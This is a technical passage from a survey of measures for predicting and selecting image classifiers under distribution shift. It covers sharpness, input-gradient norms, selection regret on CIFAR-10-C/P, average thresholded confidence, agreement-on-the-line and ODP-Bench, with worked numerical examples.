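Differences in training recipe cause similar trouble within a single architecture. Among the ResNet-18 networks, sharpness correlated strongly with clean error within each combination of augmentation and mixup, but not across combinations. The pattern was even less clear on corrupted images. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that augmentation increases sharpness, whether it is measured on augmented or original training images. If AugMix, which greatly improves accuracy on corrupted images, also raises sharpness, a rule that selects flat networks would reject the networks that handle corruption best. Nakai and colleagues did not vary augmentation in their grids, so their results can't reveal this problem.

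*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) studies networks whose weights lie between those of the original CLIP model and a fine-tuned one. Sharpness of the whole network did not capture how well these networks did on shifted data, but sharpness computed layer by layer reportedly did. The layer-by-layer measure is promising but not yet established, because the comparison covers only four models, two where mixing the weights failed and two where it helped greatly.

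Andriushchenko and colleagues also use a small mathematical model to argue that no definition of sharpness can work for all data. The model predicts $\langle x,\beta\rangle$, where each coefficient is a product of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. At a perfect fit, and with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the curvature of the loss is proportional to $v_i^2$ along $u_i$ and to $u_i^2$ along $v_i$. To remove the effect of scale, give the noise on $u_i$ a variance proportional to $|u_i|/|v_i|$ and the noise on $v_i$ the inverse. The contribution of $u_i$ is then

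$$v_i^2\cdot\frac{|u_i|}{|v_i|}=|u_iv_i|=|\beta_i|$$

and that of $v_i$ is the same. Up to a constant, average-case sharpness is therefore the sum of all $|\beta_i|$, and worst-case sharpness is the largest $|\beta_i|$.

A solution with coefficients (1, 0) has an average-case sharpness of 1, and one with (0.6, 0.6) has 1.2, so the first is flatter by that measure. Their worst-case sharpness is 1 and 0.6, so the second is flatter by that one. The average-case measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better when all of them matter about equally. In a simulation with 200 such models and mostly irrelevant inputs, even the right definition reached a rank correlation with test loss of only about 0.8. Nobody can yet derive the right definition this way for photographs and deep networks.

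### Testing whether a measure transfers

In a fair test of transfer, researchers fix the measure's direction before looking at the results on shifted data. Otherwise, distance from initialization would seem to succeed on every architecture, even though its sign is negative on NiN and positive on ResNetV2-32. When Nakai and colleagues use measures to choose runs, they fix the directions in advance, preferring small values of every measure except accuracy and negative entropy.

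The next step is to hold out an architecture. One picks the measure with the best average score on two architectures and then scores it on the third, which played no part in the choice. Applying this to the published Ψ scores for CIFAR-10-P gives:

| Target | Held-out architecture | Measure chosen on the other two | Average Ψ on those two | Ψ on the held-out one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-shifted gap | NiN | One-step sharpness | 0.26 | 0.35 |
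| Train-to-shifted gap | SimpleCNN | `sharpness.magnitude.init` | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Train-to-shifted gap | ResNetV2-32 | One-step sharpness | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Clean-to-shifted drop | NiN | WAIC penalty | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Clean-to-shifted drop | SimpleCNN | Input-gradient norm | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Clean-to-shifted drop | ResNetV2-32 | Hessian trace | 0.33 | −0.10 |

For the train-to-shifted gap, the chosen measure keeps a positive score every time. For the drop, the measure chosen for ResNetV2-32 is the Hessian trace, which does slightly worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10-C, the measures chosen for the drop fail to transfer to both ResNetV2-32 (−0.11, again with the Hessian trace) and NiN (−0.05, with distance from initialization).

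Even the successes are fragile. When ResNetV2-32 is the held-out network for the train-to-shifted gap, one-step sharpness beats the inverse margin by only 0.003 on the other two networks. On ResNetV2-32 itself, one-step sharpness scores 0.26, while the inverse margin would have scored 0.08. There are also only three such tests, one per architecture, and all three architectures are convolutional.

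Any average should come with a separate score for each architecture, ideally computed from only the hyperparameters that all the grids share. For NiN, that means leaving out the depth and width groups. The SimpleCNN score needs to be computed at a single severity, so that a difference in noise strength is not mistaken for a difference between architectures.

Missing values need the same attention, especially for the path norm, which probably has valid values in only 43 of the 582 groups on ResNetV2-32. If a measure had no relation to the target and each group independently scored 1 or −1, Ψ would have a standard error of 0.15 over 43 groups, compared with 0.04 over 582. On NiN, one norm measure has 718 valid groups out of 1,296. The pooled average gives scores with missing groups full weight. Publishing the number of valid groups beside each score, and comparing two measures only on groups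 where both have values, would prevent this. If the computation fails mainly for runs with extreme weights, the remaining groups are also not a fair sample of the grid.

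## Choosing a trained model with a measure

Someone who has trained hundreds of networks but can use only one needs a measure that picks a good network more than one that ranks them all well. Kendall's correlation covers all comparable pairs of runs, so a measure can score well on it and still rank a poor run first. Nakai and colleagues therefore also tested picking the run with the best value of a measure. On average, picking by sharpness or by the input-gradient norm gave a smaller train-to-shifted gap than picking by clean validation accuracy. It is unclear from the published intervals whether that advantage is real, and a run with a small gap can still have low accuracy on noisy images.

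### The selection test

The test has four steps:

1. Form a candidate set of finished runs that share an architecture, a hyperparameter sweep and a shifted test set. Keep only runs with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01.
2. Fix the direction of the measure before looking at any shifted results.
3. Choose the run with the best value.
4. Compare its train-to-shifted gap with the smallest and largest gaps in the set.

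With $g$ for the train-to-shifted gap, the regret and the normalized regret are

$$\text{regret}=g_{\text{chosen}}-g_{\text{best}},\qquad \text{normalized regret}=\frac{g_{\text{chosen}}-g_{\text{best}}}{g_{\text{worst}}-g_{\text{best}}}$$

A choice is a top-20% hit if the chosen run is among the 20% of runs in the set with the smallest gaps, rounded up to a whole number of runs.

In an invented set of ten runs, the gaps are 18, 19, 20, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 and 28 points. If the run with the lowest sharpness has a gap of 20, the regret is 2 points and the normalized regret is 2/10 = 0.20. The top 20 percent contains only the runs with gaps of 18 and 19, so the choice is a miss. A random pick has an expected normalized regret of 0.52 and a hit rate of 0.20.

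Both scores also depend on the other runs in the pool. Adding a failed run with a gap of 48 points triples the range, so the normalized regret of the same choice falls to 0.07. The choice also becomes a hit, because a fifth of eleven runs, rounded up, is three. The expected regret of a random pick falls too, from 0.52 to 0.25. Regrets from different pools are therefore hard to compare without the expected regret of a random pick from each pool.

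### Results over 26 candidate sets

The analysis has 13 candidate sets for CIFAR-10-C and 13 for CIFAR-10-P. Twelve of the 26 contain SimpleCNN runs, eight NiN and six ResNetV2-32. These are the average normalized regrets, with 95 percent intervals from resampling the sets:

| Basis of the choice | Mean normalized regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| `sharpness.magnitude.init` | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
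| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
| One-step sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097 to 0.196 |
| Clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.122 to 0.275 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.206 | 0.138 to 0.283 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.243 | 0.163 to 0.325 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |
| Clean validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 |
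| Distance from initialization | 0.753 | 0.671 to 0.831 |

The measures in the first seven rows are clearly better than a random choice, and distance from initialization is clearly worse. The input-gradient norm gives a top-20% hit in 17 of the 26 sets, one-step sharpness in 16, and `sharpness.magnitude.init` in 15. A random choice would give about five hits on average.

Of the forty measures, adaptive sharpness has the highest Kendall correlation over all runs with the gap on both shifted test sets. Yet choosing a run by adaptive sharpness gives a higher regret than choosing by clean accuracy. The choice depends only on the run with the lowest value, and that run may be unusual.

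The intervals do not show whether any measure beats clean validation accuracy. Clean accuracy and `sharpness.magnitude.init` differ by 0.046, and their intervals overlap widely. That overlap is weak evidence, because all the measures are compared on the same sets, and a difficult set tends to raise all the regrets together. A paired interval, computed from the difference within each set, removes this shared variation. For cross-entropy and ECE, the separate intervals overlap almost completely, but the paired difference of 0.011 in favour of cross-entropy has an interval of 0.003 to 0.023. Nakai and colleagues publish no paired interval for sharpness or the input-gradient norm against clean accuracy, which is the comparison a practitioner would most want.

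The advantage is also less certain because `sharpness.magnitude.init` is the best of forty measures on these sets, and the best of forty noisy averages usually looks better than it is. Another reason for doubt is that the resampling treats the sets as independent, although the same runs appear in both a CIFAR-10-C set and a CIFAR-10-P set. Most of the advantage comes from CIFAR-10-P, where the regret is 0.104, compared with 0.186 for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, the regret is 0.160, compared with 0.170 for clean accuracy.

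### Removing the training-loss filter

The limit of 0.01 on training cross-entropy excludes about a quarter of the runs, 3,293 of 12,975. Nakai and colleagues say that they have no record of where the threshold came from, so it does not count as a choice made in advance. They repeated the analysis without it, which gives 28 candidate sets:

| Basis of the choice | Regret with the filter | Regret without it |
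|---|---|---|
| `sharpness.magnitude.init` | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| One-step sharpness | 0.144 | 0.243 |
| Clean validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.300 |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.292 |
| ECE | 0.206 | 0.286 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.243 | 0.153 |
| Path norm (22 sets) | 0.435 | 0.153 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.581 | 0.328 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |

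The path norm goes from slightly worse than random to one of the better measures, and clean accuracy falls well behind `sharpness.magnitude.init`. Using a threshold matters much more than its exact value, since the comparisons that the study repeated at 0.005 and 0.020 gave results close to those at 0.01.

The likely reason is that the test rewards a small train-to-shifted gap, and a network that has learned little has a small gap. An extreme example is a network that gives every class a probability of 10 percent for every image. Like the network that labels everything "frog", it has a gap close to zero, so it would count as the best run in almost any set. Its input-gradient norm is exactly zero, because its output does not depend on the image, and its calibration error is close to zero. Choosing by either measure would select this useless network and give a regret of about zero, while choosing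 by clean accuracy would avoid it and give a high regret.

Partly fitted networks have a similar but weaker effect. Weights often grow during training, so the run with the smallest path norm or weight norm may often be one that has barely trained. That would explain why both measures improve so much when such runs are added to the pool.

Among well-fitted networks, the path norm may mostly reflect the training recipe. In Zhang and Louis's ResNet-50 experiments, the path norm of a fitted network kept rising under Adam but slowly fell under SGD with momentum. They used a different formula for the path norm, so this is only a plausible explanation for the 0.435.

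Jiang and colleagues, who stopped training at a fixed loss, had criticized an earlier study for comparing models with vastly different training errors.

### A small gap or an accurate network

The filter makes the test much more meaningful. Training accuracies in the filtered pool differ by at most 1.44 points, so a run with a small gap also has nearly the highest shifted accuracy. Without the filter, a run can have the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy on every set of images, as run B does in the invented example at the start. The regret of 0.300 for clean accuracy is therefore no evidence that clean accuracy selects worse networks for noisy images, and the regret of 0.071 for `sharpness.magnitude.init` does not show that this measure selects good ones.

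Even with the filter, 1.44 points could matter for the comparison with clean accuracy. If the gaps in a typical set range over 20 points, a difference of 0.046 in normalized regret is only 0.9 points. Suppose the run chosen by sharpness has 98.8 percent training accuracy and 70.0 percent shifted accuracy, and the run chosen by clean accuracy has 99.9 percent and 70.2 percent. Their gaps are 28.8 and 29.7 points, so the first run scores better on the test, although the second classifies more noisy images correctly. This probably hurts clean accuracy more than sharpness, because a run that does well on clean validation images is also likely to fit its training images closely.

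The published selection results report only gaps for the chosen models. The main analysis uses the train-to-shifted gap, and the tests of transfer between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P also use the clean-to-shifted drop. Scoring the same choices by shifted accuracy would resolve the question. For now, clean validation accuracy is a reasonable default, and sharpness and the input-gradient norm are promising for choosing among runs that already fit the training data well.

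### Differences between architectures

For each architecture, the study reports the average regret of each family of measures:

| Family | SimpleCNN (12 sets) | ResNetV2-32 (6 sets) | NiN (8 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.217 | 0.350 | 0.136 |
| Gradients | 0.180 | 0.307 | 0.217 |
| Information criteria | 0.173 | 0.332 | 0.277 |
| Sharpness | 0.254 | 0.338 | 0.312 |
| Size and output | 0.229 | 0.394 | 0.448 |
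| Norms and margins | 0.442 | 0.536 | 0.573 |
| Training and validation accuracy and loss | 0.221 | 0.325 | 0.346 |
| Random choice | 0.389 | 0.364 | 0.425 |

A family's average is the regret to expect from picking one of its measures at random, and individual measures can differ widely from it. The sharpness family averages 0.291 over all architectures, but its measures range from 0.132 for `sharpness.magnitude.init` to 0.659 for a PAC-Bayes bound based on distance from initialization. Validation accuracy alone has a pooled regret of 0.178, but the group of training and validation figures averages 0.283 because it also includes validation loss (0.435) and training accuracy (0.341). Comparing a family with this group therefore makes validation accuracy look weaker than it is.

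On ResNetV2-32, no family of measures is much better than random choice. The gradient measures have the best average, 0.307 (interval 0.225 to 0.389), compared with 0.364 for random choice. Every family also has a lower top-20% hit rate than random choice, whose rate of 0.204 would average about six hits in 30 choices. The gradient measures give 4 hits in 30, the calibration measures give 2 in 30, and the size and norm measures give none. Only the group of training and validation figures has a higher hit rate than random choice, at 0.250.

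On this network, the better families have slightly lower regret but fewer hits, which suggests that they help to avoid the worst runs but not to find the best ones. With six candidate sets, this could be partly chance, but it agrees with the reversed correlations on ResNetV2-32 and with the weak correlations that *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* reports for the simplest definitions of sharpness on ResNet-18.

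Calibration does best on NiN, with a regret of 0.136 and a hit rate of 0.700. As with the rank correlations, this may be because larger NiNs have smaller gaps.

### Results at a single noise severity

The main CIFAR-10-C sets appear to mix runs tested at different noise strengths. Separating the runs by severity turns the 13 sets into 27, which would not happen if each set had a single severity. In a mixed set, a run can have the smallest gap simply because it faced the weakest noise, so the results at a single severity are a fairer test:

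| Basis of the choice | Severity 1 (5 sets) | 2 (4 sets) | 3 (10 sets) | 4 (4 sets) | 5 (4 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sharpness | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.138 | 0.102 | 0.103 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.131 | 0.319 | 0.168 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| `sharpness.magnitude.init` | 0.138 | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.199 | 0.234 |
| Clean validation accuracy | 0.129 | 0.171 | 0.346 | 0.331 | 0.365 |
| Parameter count | 0.176 | 0.322 | 0.328 | 0.104 | 0.365 |
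| Random choice | 0.335 | 0.396 | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.508 |

One-step sharpness has the lowest regret of all the measures and baselines at severities 2 to 5. Clean accuracy does well under the faintest noise but much worse from severity 3 up. Averaged over the 27 sets, the regret is about 0.11 for one-step sharpness and 0.28 for clean accuracy. The two are almost equal in the mixed CIFAR-10-C sets, at 0.165 and 0.170, so the case for sharpness is considerably stronger when the noise is held constant.

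The row for parameter count suggests that a measure can achieve a low average regret by luck when there are only a few sets. Only SimpleCNN has results at all five severities, so the four sets at severity 4 should contain only SimpleCNN runs, which all have the same number of parameters. Choosing by parameter count then means picking arbitrarily among tied runs. Yet its regret at severity 4 is 0.104, almost the same as the 0.102 of one-step sharpness and far below the 0.526 expected from random choice.

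The good results for sharpness at several severities are also not independent, because they probably come from the same hyperparameter settings. The ten sets at severity 3 are the best evidence, since they cover all three architectures, but the study gives no intervals for them. Rankings also change between neighbouring severities, and none of the five best measures at severity 1 is among the five best at severity 2. Nakai and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

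### Calibration after controlling for training fit

Some correlation between calibration error and the train-to-shifted gap remains after removing the effects of training cross-entropy and training error. Over all three architectures, the Ψ of ECE changes from 0.101 to 0.106 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.177 to 0.152 on CIFAR-10-P. Nakai and colleagues also tested whether the remaining part helps to choose a run, by choosing the run whose calibration was best relative to what the regression on cross-entropy and training error predicted.

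With the filter, this adjustment made the choices worse. The regret of ECE rose from 0.206 to 0.307, a paired difference of 0.101 with an interval of 0.036 to 0.180. The regret of maximum calibration error rose from 0.219 to 0.382, close to the 0.394 of random choice. Ordinary cross-entropy had a regret of 0.195, lower than that of either adjusted measure.

Without the filter, the result reverses. The adjustment lowers the regret of ECE from 0.286 to about 0.12, a reduction of 0.162 with an interval of 0.037 to 0.296. Adjusted ECE would then be among the best measures in the unfiltered pool. The gap target is again probably the reason. Ordinary ECE on training images tends to favour closely fitted networks. The adjustment removes much of that preference, so poorly fitted networks, which have small gaps, are more likely to be chosen.

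The adjusted measure is also a severe test of whether calibration adds anything, because it discards the information in the training loss instead of adding to it. A more direct test would choose runs by cross-entropy and ECE together and compare the regret with that of choosing by cross-entropy alone. On the filtered runs, the existing results give no reason to compute ECE to choose a run, since cross-entropy is simpler and leads to slightly better choices.

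## Adding corrupted images to the evidence

A measure computed from clean data can predict only one accuracy per network, regardless of the test set, as Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. The prediction is therefore the same for foggy, noisy and undamaged images. Predicting accuracy on a particular shift requires some information about that shift. Researchers have tried to get this information by corrupting clean images themselves, using labels from another shift, and running networks on unlabeled shifted images.

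### Corrupting the validation images

Anyone with labelled validation images can blur them or add noise and then measure a network's error on them. This corrupted validation error is almost a direct test of how the network will perform on new images with the same kind of damage. But people rarely know the damage in advance, so the more important question is how well error on one kind of damage predicts error under a different shift.

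Wenzel and colleagues tested this in their study of natural shifts. They grouped the study's 36 datasets into ten tasks. The datasets in each task share the same classes but differ in style, location or source. For each pair of clean and shifted datasets, they calculated the rank correlation between networks' error on the shifted images and other quantities, including their error on clean test images and on corrupted copies of those images. They then averaged the correlations over the pairs, weighting each task equally.

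Shifted error had an average correlation of 0.49 with clean error and 0.44 with corrupted error. Clean and corrupted error correlated with each other at 0.68. To test whether corrupted error improves on the prediction from clean error, Wenzel and colleagues fitted a line that predicts shifted error from clean error and correlated the residuals with corrupted error. The average correlation was 0.01. Log-likelihood and error under adversarial attack also added little, and calibration error on clean images did not predict shifted error.

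The best predictor was error on other shifted datasets from the same task, which remained informative after the adjustment for clean error. A network's error on real sketches therefore predicts its error on real paintings better than its error on artificially blurred photographs does. Error on corrupted images was a better predictor when networks were trained on artificial images, such as clip art or simulated scenes, and tested on real photographs than when the direction was reversed.

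These results concern natural shifts, so they do not show how well error on blurred validation images would predict error under noise. However, adversarial error on clean images correlated strongly with error on the corrupted copies, and Wenzel and colleagues conclude that adversarial tests are informative about artificial corruptions. This is consistent with the input-gradient norm, which is related to adversarial error, scoring relatively well under noise.

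Corrupted validation error can also be misleading, because different kinds of damage affect different features. In the earlier example, two linear classifiers have equal clean accuracy, but one uses a coarse feature and the other a fine one. On noisy validation images, the coarse classifier has an accuracy of 81.4 percent and the fine one 57.8 percent. If the later images instead have uneven lighting, which adds a variance of 3 to the coarse feature and doesn't affect the fine one, the coarse classifier's probit value falls to $1/\sqrt{4}=0.5$, an accuracy of 69.1 percent, while the fine classifier stays at 84.1 percent. Choosing by accuracy on the noisy validation images would therefore select the worse classifier for the later images.

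Guillory and colleagues found a similar limit when they used corrupted images to learn to predict drops in accuracy. They fitted a regression on artificially altered ImageNet images to predict the loss of accuracy from the distance between two sets of images in a network's internal features. Most of the distances they tried were useful for types of corruption that the regression had not been fitted to. On natural shifts, however, these distances gave worse predictions than taking the network's average confidence as its accuracy.

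### Using labels from one shift to choose a measure for another

Labels from a different shift can also help to decide which measure to trust. Nakai and colleagues tested this by choosing a measure from results on CIFAR-10-C and using it on CIFAR-10-P, and the other way round. They used ten candidate sets of runs: four of SimpleCNN, three of ResNetV2-32 and three of NiN. For each set, the procedure was as follows:

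1. Leave that set out and compute the regret of 36 measures on the other nine, using labelled results from the first shift.
2. Pick the family with the lowest average regret, then the best measure in that family.
3. Use this measure to choose a run from the set that was left out.
4. Compute the regret of that run on the second shift.

They compared the result with several references. One chose the measure by its success at finding small clean gaps, so it used no shifted images. Another, which they call target-aware, appears to have used the other nine sets' results on the second shift itself. The table gives normalized regrets, where lower is better:

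| Basis of the choice | Gap, C to P | Gap, P to C | Drop, C to P | Drop, P to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure chosen on the other shift | 0.196 | 0.274 | 0.260 | 0.352 |
| Measure chosen on clean data | 0.159 | 0.207 | 0.239 | 0.295 |
| Measure chosen on the target shift | 0.211 | 0.249 | 0.295 | 0.317 |
| Always cross-entropy | 0.197 | 0.247 | 0.286 | 0.341 |
| Always expected calibration error | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.280 | 0.326 |
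| Random run | 0.377 | 0.421 | 0.405 | 0.449 |

"Gap" means the train-to-shifted gap, and "drop" means the clean-to-shifted drop. Choosing a measure with labels from the other shift was better than picking a run at random in all four columns, but never better than choosing the measure on clean data. Regrets were higher for the drop than for the gap. With only ten sets, the differences between the non-random rows may be due to chance. In the first column, for example, the interval is 0.070 to 0.296 for the measure chosen on the other shift and 0.093 to 0.318 for the one chosen on clean data.

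In the target-aware row, the procedure used results from the target shift and still did no better than with clean data. This suggests that the difference between the two shifts was not the main problem. The difficulty seems to be in applying a choice made on nine sets of networks to a tenth. Step 2 may contribute, because a family with a good average may not contain the best measure.

The ResNetV2-32 results support this explanation. For the drop, the ranking of families from the other nine sets correlated at −0.42 with their ranking on the ResNetV2-32 set, in both directions. Both shifts are Gaussian noise, so a change in the type of damage can't explain a reversed ranking. However, seven of the nine sets used for each choice come from SimpleCNN and NiN, where several measures relate to the drop in the opposite way.

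The experiment uses the labels indirectly, to choose a measure. If the candidate runs can be tested on the labelled shift, their accuracy there is itself a predictor, and Wenzel and colleagues found that this kind of predictor was the best. The indirect use makes more sense when the new networks cannot be tested on the labelled shift, for example because only the old results are available.

### Average thresholded confidence

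Often the shifted images are available but nobody has labelled them. Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate a network's accuracy on such images from its confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Compute the network's confidence on every clean validation image.
2. Find a threshold $t$ such that the share of validation images with confidence below $t$ equals the network's validation error.
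3. Run the network on the unlabelled shifted images. The share with confidence of at least $t$ is the predicted accuracy.

In symbols, with $s(x)$ for the confidence on image $x$,

$$\Pr_{\text{clean}}\big[s(x)<t\big]=1-A_{\text{clean}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{shift}}=\Pr_{\text{shift}}\big[s(x)\ge t\big]$$

Here is an invented example with ten validation images and ten shifted ones:

| Images | Confidences |
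|---|---|
| Clean validation | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.62, 0.55 |
| Shifted, unlabelled | 0.98, 0.96, 0.91, 0.83, 0.74, 0.68, 0.64, 0.57, 0.49, 0.41 |

The network gets two of the ten validation images wrong, so two validation confidences must fall below the threshold. A threshold of 0.70 meets this condition. Five of the ten shifted images have a confidence above 0.70, so the predicted accuracy is 50 percent. The two validation errors do not have to be the two least confident answers, because the threshold only has to match the number of errors.

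Guillory and colleagues' method, difference of confidences, needs the same information. In its simplest form, it subtracts the fall in average confidence from clean accuracy. In the example, average confidence falls 13.2 points, from 0.853 on the validation images to 0.721 on the shifted ones, so the forecast is $80-13.2=66.8$ percent. Using average confidence on the shifted images as the forecast gives 72.1 percent.

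ATC has an advantage when a network is overconfident. If rescaling changes the confidence values but keeps all images in the same order, ATC's threshold shifts with the values and its accuracy estimate stays the same. The estimate from difference of confidences can change, because stretching the values also stretches the drop in average confidence that the method uses. Garg and colleagues report that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

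The method fails when the relation between confidence and correctness changes. In the example, suppose the network is wrong on two of the five confident shifted images and right on one of the other five. Its true accuracy is then 40 percent, and ATC's estimate is 10 points too high. In a more extreme case, a network might label every heavily noisy image "frog" with a confidence of 0.99. ATC would then predict 100 percent accuracy, while the true figure would be about 10 percent.

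No method can rule out such failures from unlabelled images alone. Two shifts could have the same images but different correct labels, and any method would then give the same forecast for both, although the network's accuracy differs. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, identifying the accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier, so every method relies on some assumption about the shift. For mild corruptions the labels stay fixed, and the key assumption is that wrong answers remain less confident than right ones. Researchers can test this assumption in advance on corrupted validation images, whose labels are known, but only for the corruptions they think to include.

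### Agreement on the line

Baek and colleagues use several networks at once. The agreement of two networks is the share of images to which they assign the same class, and computing it takes no labels. For many pairs of networks, Baek and colleagues plotted agreement on shifted images against agreement on clean ones, after the probit transform. They found three regularities:

- Where clean and shifted accuracy lie close to a line, the agreements do too.
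- The two lines then have nearly the same slope and intercept.
- Where the relation between the accuracies is weak, the relation between the agreements is also weak.

The second regularity holds only for neural networks. For random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods, the agreement line differed from the accuracy line. It is not obvious why the two lines should coincide, and Baek and colleagues leave the question open.

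The simpler version of the method, ALine-S, fits a line to the agreements and then applies it to each network's clean validation accuracy. For CIFAR-10-C fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95 percent clean accuracy has a probit value of 1.645, so the forecast is $\Phi(0.870\times1.645-0.239)=\Phi(1.192)$, or 88.3 percent. The line fitted with labels gives 87.4 percent, so forecasting without labels changes the result by less than a point here.

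ALine-S gives equal forecasts to networks with equal clean accuracy, so it can't rank them any better than clean accuracy does. A second version, ALine-D, can. For two networks $h$ and $h'$, write $G$ for their agreement and $a$ for the fitted slope. If accuracies and agreements share a line, then

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A^{h}_{\text{shift}})+\Phi^{-1}(A^{h'}_{\text{shift}})}{2}=\Phi^{-1}(G_{\text{shift}})+a\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A^{h}_{\text{clean}})+\Phi^{-1}(A^{h'}_{\text{clean}})}{2}-\Phi^{-1}(G_{\text{clean}})\right)$$

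Every term on the right side of the equation can be computed without labels for the shifted images. Each pair of networks gives one such equation, and with at least three networks, least squares gives an estimate for each network. A network that agrees unusually little with the others on shifted images gets a lower estimate, even if its clean accuracy is high.

Baek and colleagues compared the methods by their average error in percentage points:

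| Shifted test set | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.93 |
| CIFAR-10-C snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 5.49 |
| CIFAR-10-C saturation | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.57 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 5.02 |

ALine-D and ATC are both accurate on the three corruptions, but clean accuracy is already a good predictor on all three. They do not include Gaussian noise, where a better predictor is most needed. On the two WILDS sets, where the accuracies do not follow a line closely, every method has errors of about 5 points or more. ATC is also less accurate for networks that do badly on shifted data.

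In another test, ALine-D used 29 other networks to estimate one ResNet-18's accuracy on every corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the true accuracies. This correlation measures how well the method orders corruptions by difficulty for one network. Ordering networks under one corruption is harder, because accuracy usually varies much less between good networks than between mild and severe corruption.

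The third regularity is useful even where the forecasts fail. If the agreements under some noise do not follow a line, the accuracies probably do not either, so choosing a network by clean accuracy is risky. Checking the agreements requires only unlabelled noisy images and several networks, which can be saved copies of one network from different stages of training. With copies of a ResNet-18 saved every five passes through the data, ALine-D had an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1.

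High agreement can also come from shared mistakes. If noise makes every network in the pool label every image "frog", they will always agree, and the accuracy estimates will be far too high.

### Ten methods on 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods that use unlabelled shifted images. They tested 1,444 trained models on 29 shifted datasets, including corruptions, new photographs, changes of style and background, and changes in the share of demographic groups. The CIFAR-10 pool has 57 networks, from 19 architectures with three random seeds each. For each dataset, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies.

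Neighbourhood invariance is one of the ten methods. It measures how often a network assigns the same class to slightly altered copies of an unlabelled image. These are the results for it and for the methods described above:

| Shifted test set | What changes | ATC | Agreement on the line | Neighbourhood invariance | Difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
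| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | corruption | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| TinyImageNet-C, severity 5 | corruption | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | new photographs | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| CINIC-10 | another source | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 | −0.08 |
| iWildCam | new camera sites | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Camelyon17 | new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

Yu and colleagues count a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods are effective on CIFAR-10-C. The tenth has a correlation of −0.83, so it would also be effective with its sign reversed. Only four are effective on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and STL-10, which contain different photographs of the same kinds of objects. Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

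That contrast holds for the average method but is weaker for the best ones. ATC and agreement on the line each exceed 0.7 on 16 of the 25 datasets that are not corruption benchmarks, while difference of confidences does so on only three. Corruption benchmarks can also be hard, since only two methods pass on TinyImageNet-C. Small test sets may explain some of the lower scores. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images per version, so chance can reorder networks of similar quality. But ATC scores about the same on CINIC-10, which has 70,000 images.

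The methods fail worst when networks make confident mistakes. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, most blond people in the training images are women, so networks classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. No method reaches a correlation above 0.7 there. On Waterbirds, where the background misleads the networks in a similar way, one method has a correlation of −0.96, so it ranks the models almost exactly backwards.

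Clean validation accuracy is not among the ten methods, so the scores don't show whether any of them is better than clean accuracy for choosing a network. ATC has a correlation of 0.95 on CIFAR-10-C, but clean accuracy might score nearly as high or higher in the same pool. Most of the ten methods also take more work than looking up clean accuracy, which is already known.

### The comparison nobody has matched

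The results so far do not show how much unlabelled noisy images would improve model selection over clean data alone. ODP-Bench ranks different architectures, mostly with one training recipe each for CIFAR-10, whereas Nakai and colleagues rank runs of one architecture with different hyperparameters. Nakai and colleagues did not run ATC on those runs and leave that comparison to future work, so a correlation of 0.95 in one study cannot be compared with a Ψ of 0.2 in the other.

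They also note that ATC estimates accuracy instead of ranking runs by their gaps, but this difference is easy to overcome because training accuracy and clean validation accuracy are known. Training accuracy minus the ATC forecast estimates the train-to-shifted gap, and clean validation accuracy minus the forecast estimates the clean-to-shifted drop. For example, a run with 99 percent training accuracy and a 70 percent forecast has an estimated train-to-shifted gap of 29 points. One could then choose runs from the same candidate sets by this estimate, by sharpness and by clean accuracy, and compare their regrets and their accuracies on noisy images.

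ATC should have the advantage in such a test, so it would be more informative to check whether adding sharpness or the input-gradient norm to the ATC forecast improves the choice. If neither does, they are worth computing only when no shifted images are available. The result could also depend on the severity of the noise, since networks that stay confident while they fail would make ATC's forecasts least accurate at high severities.
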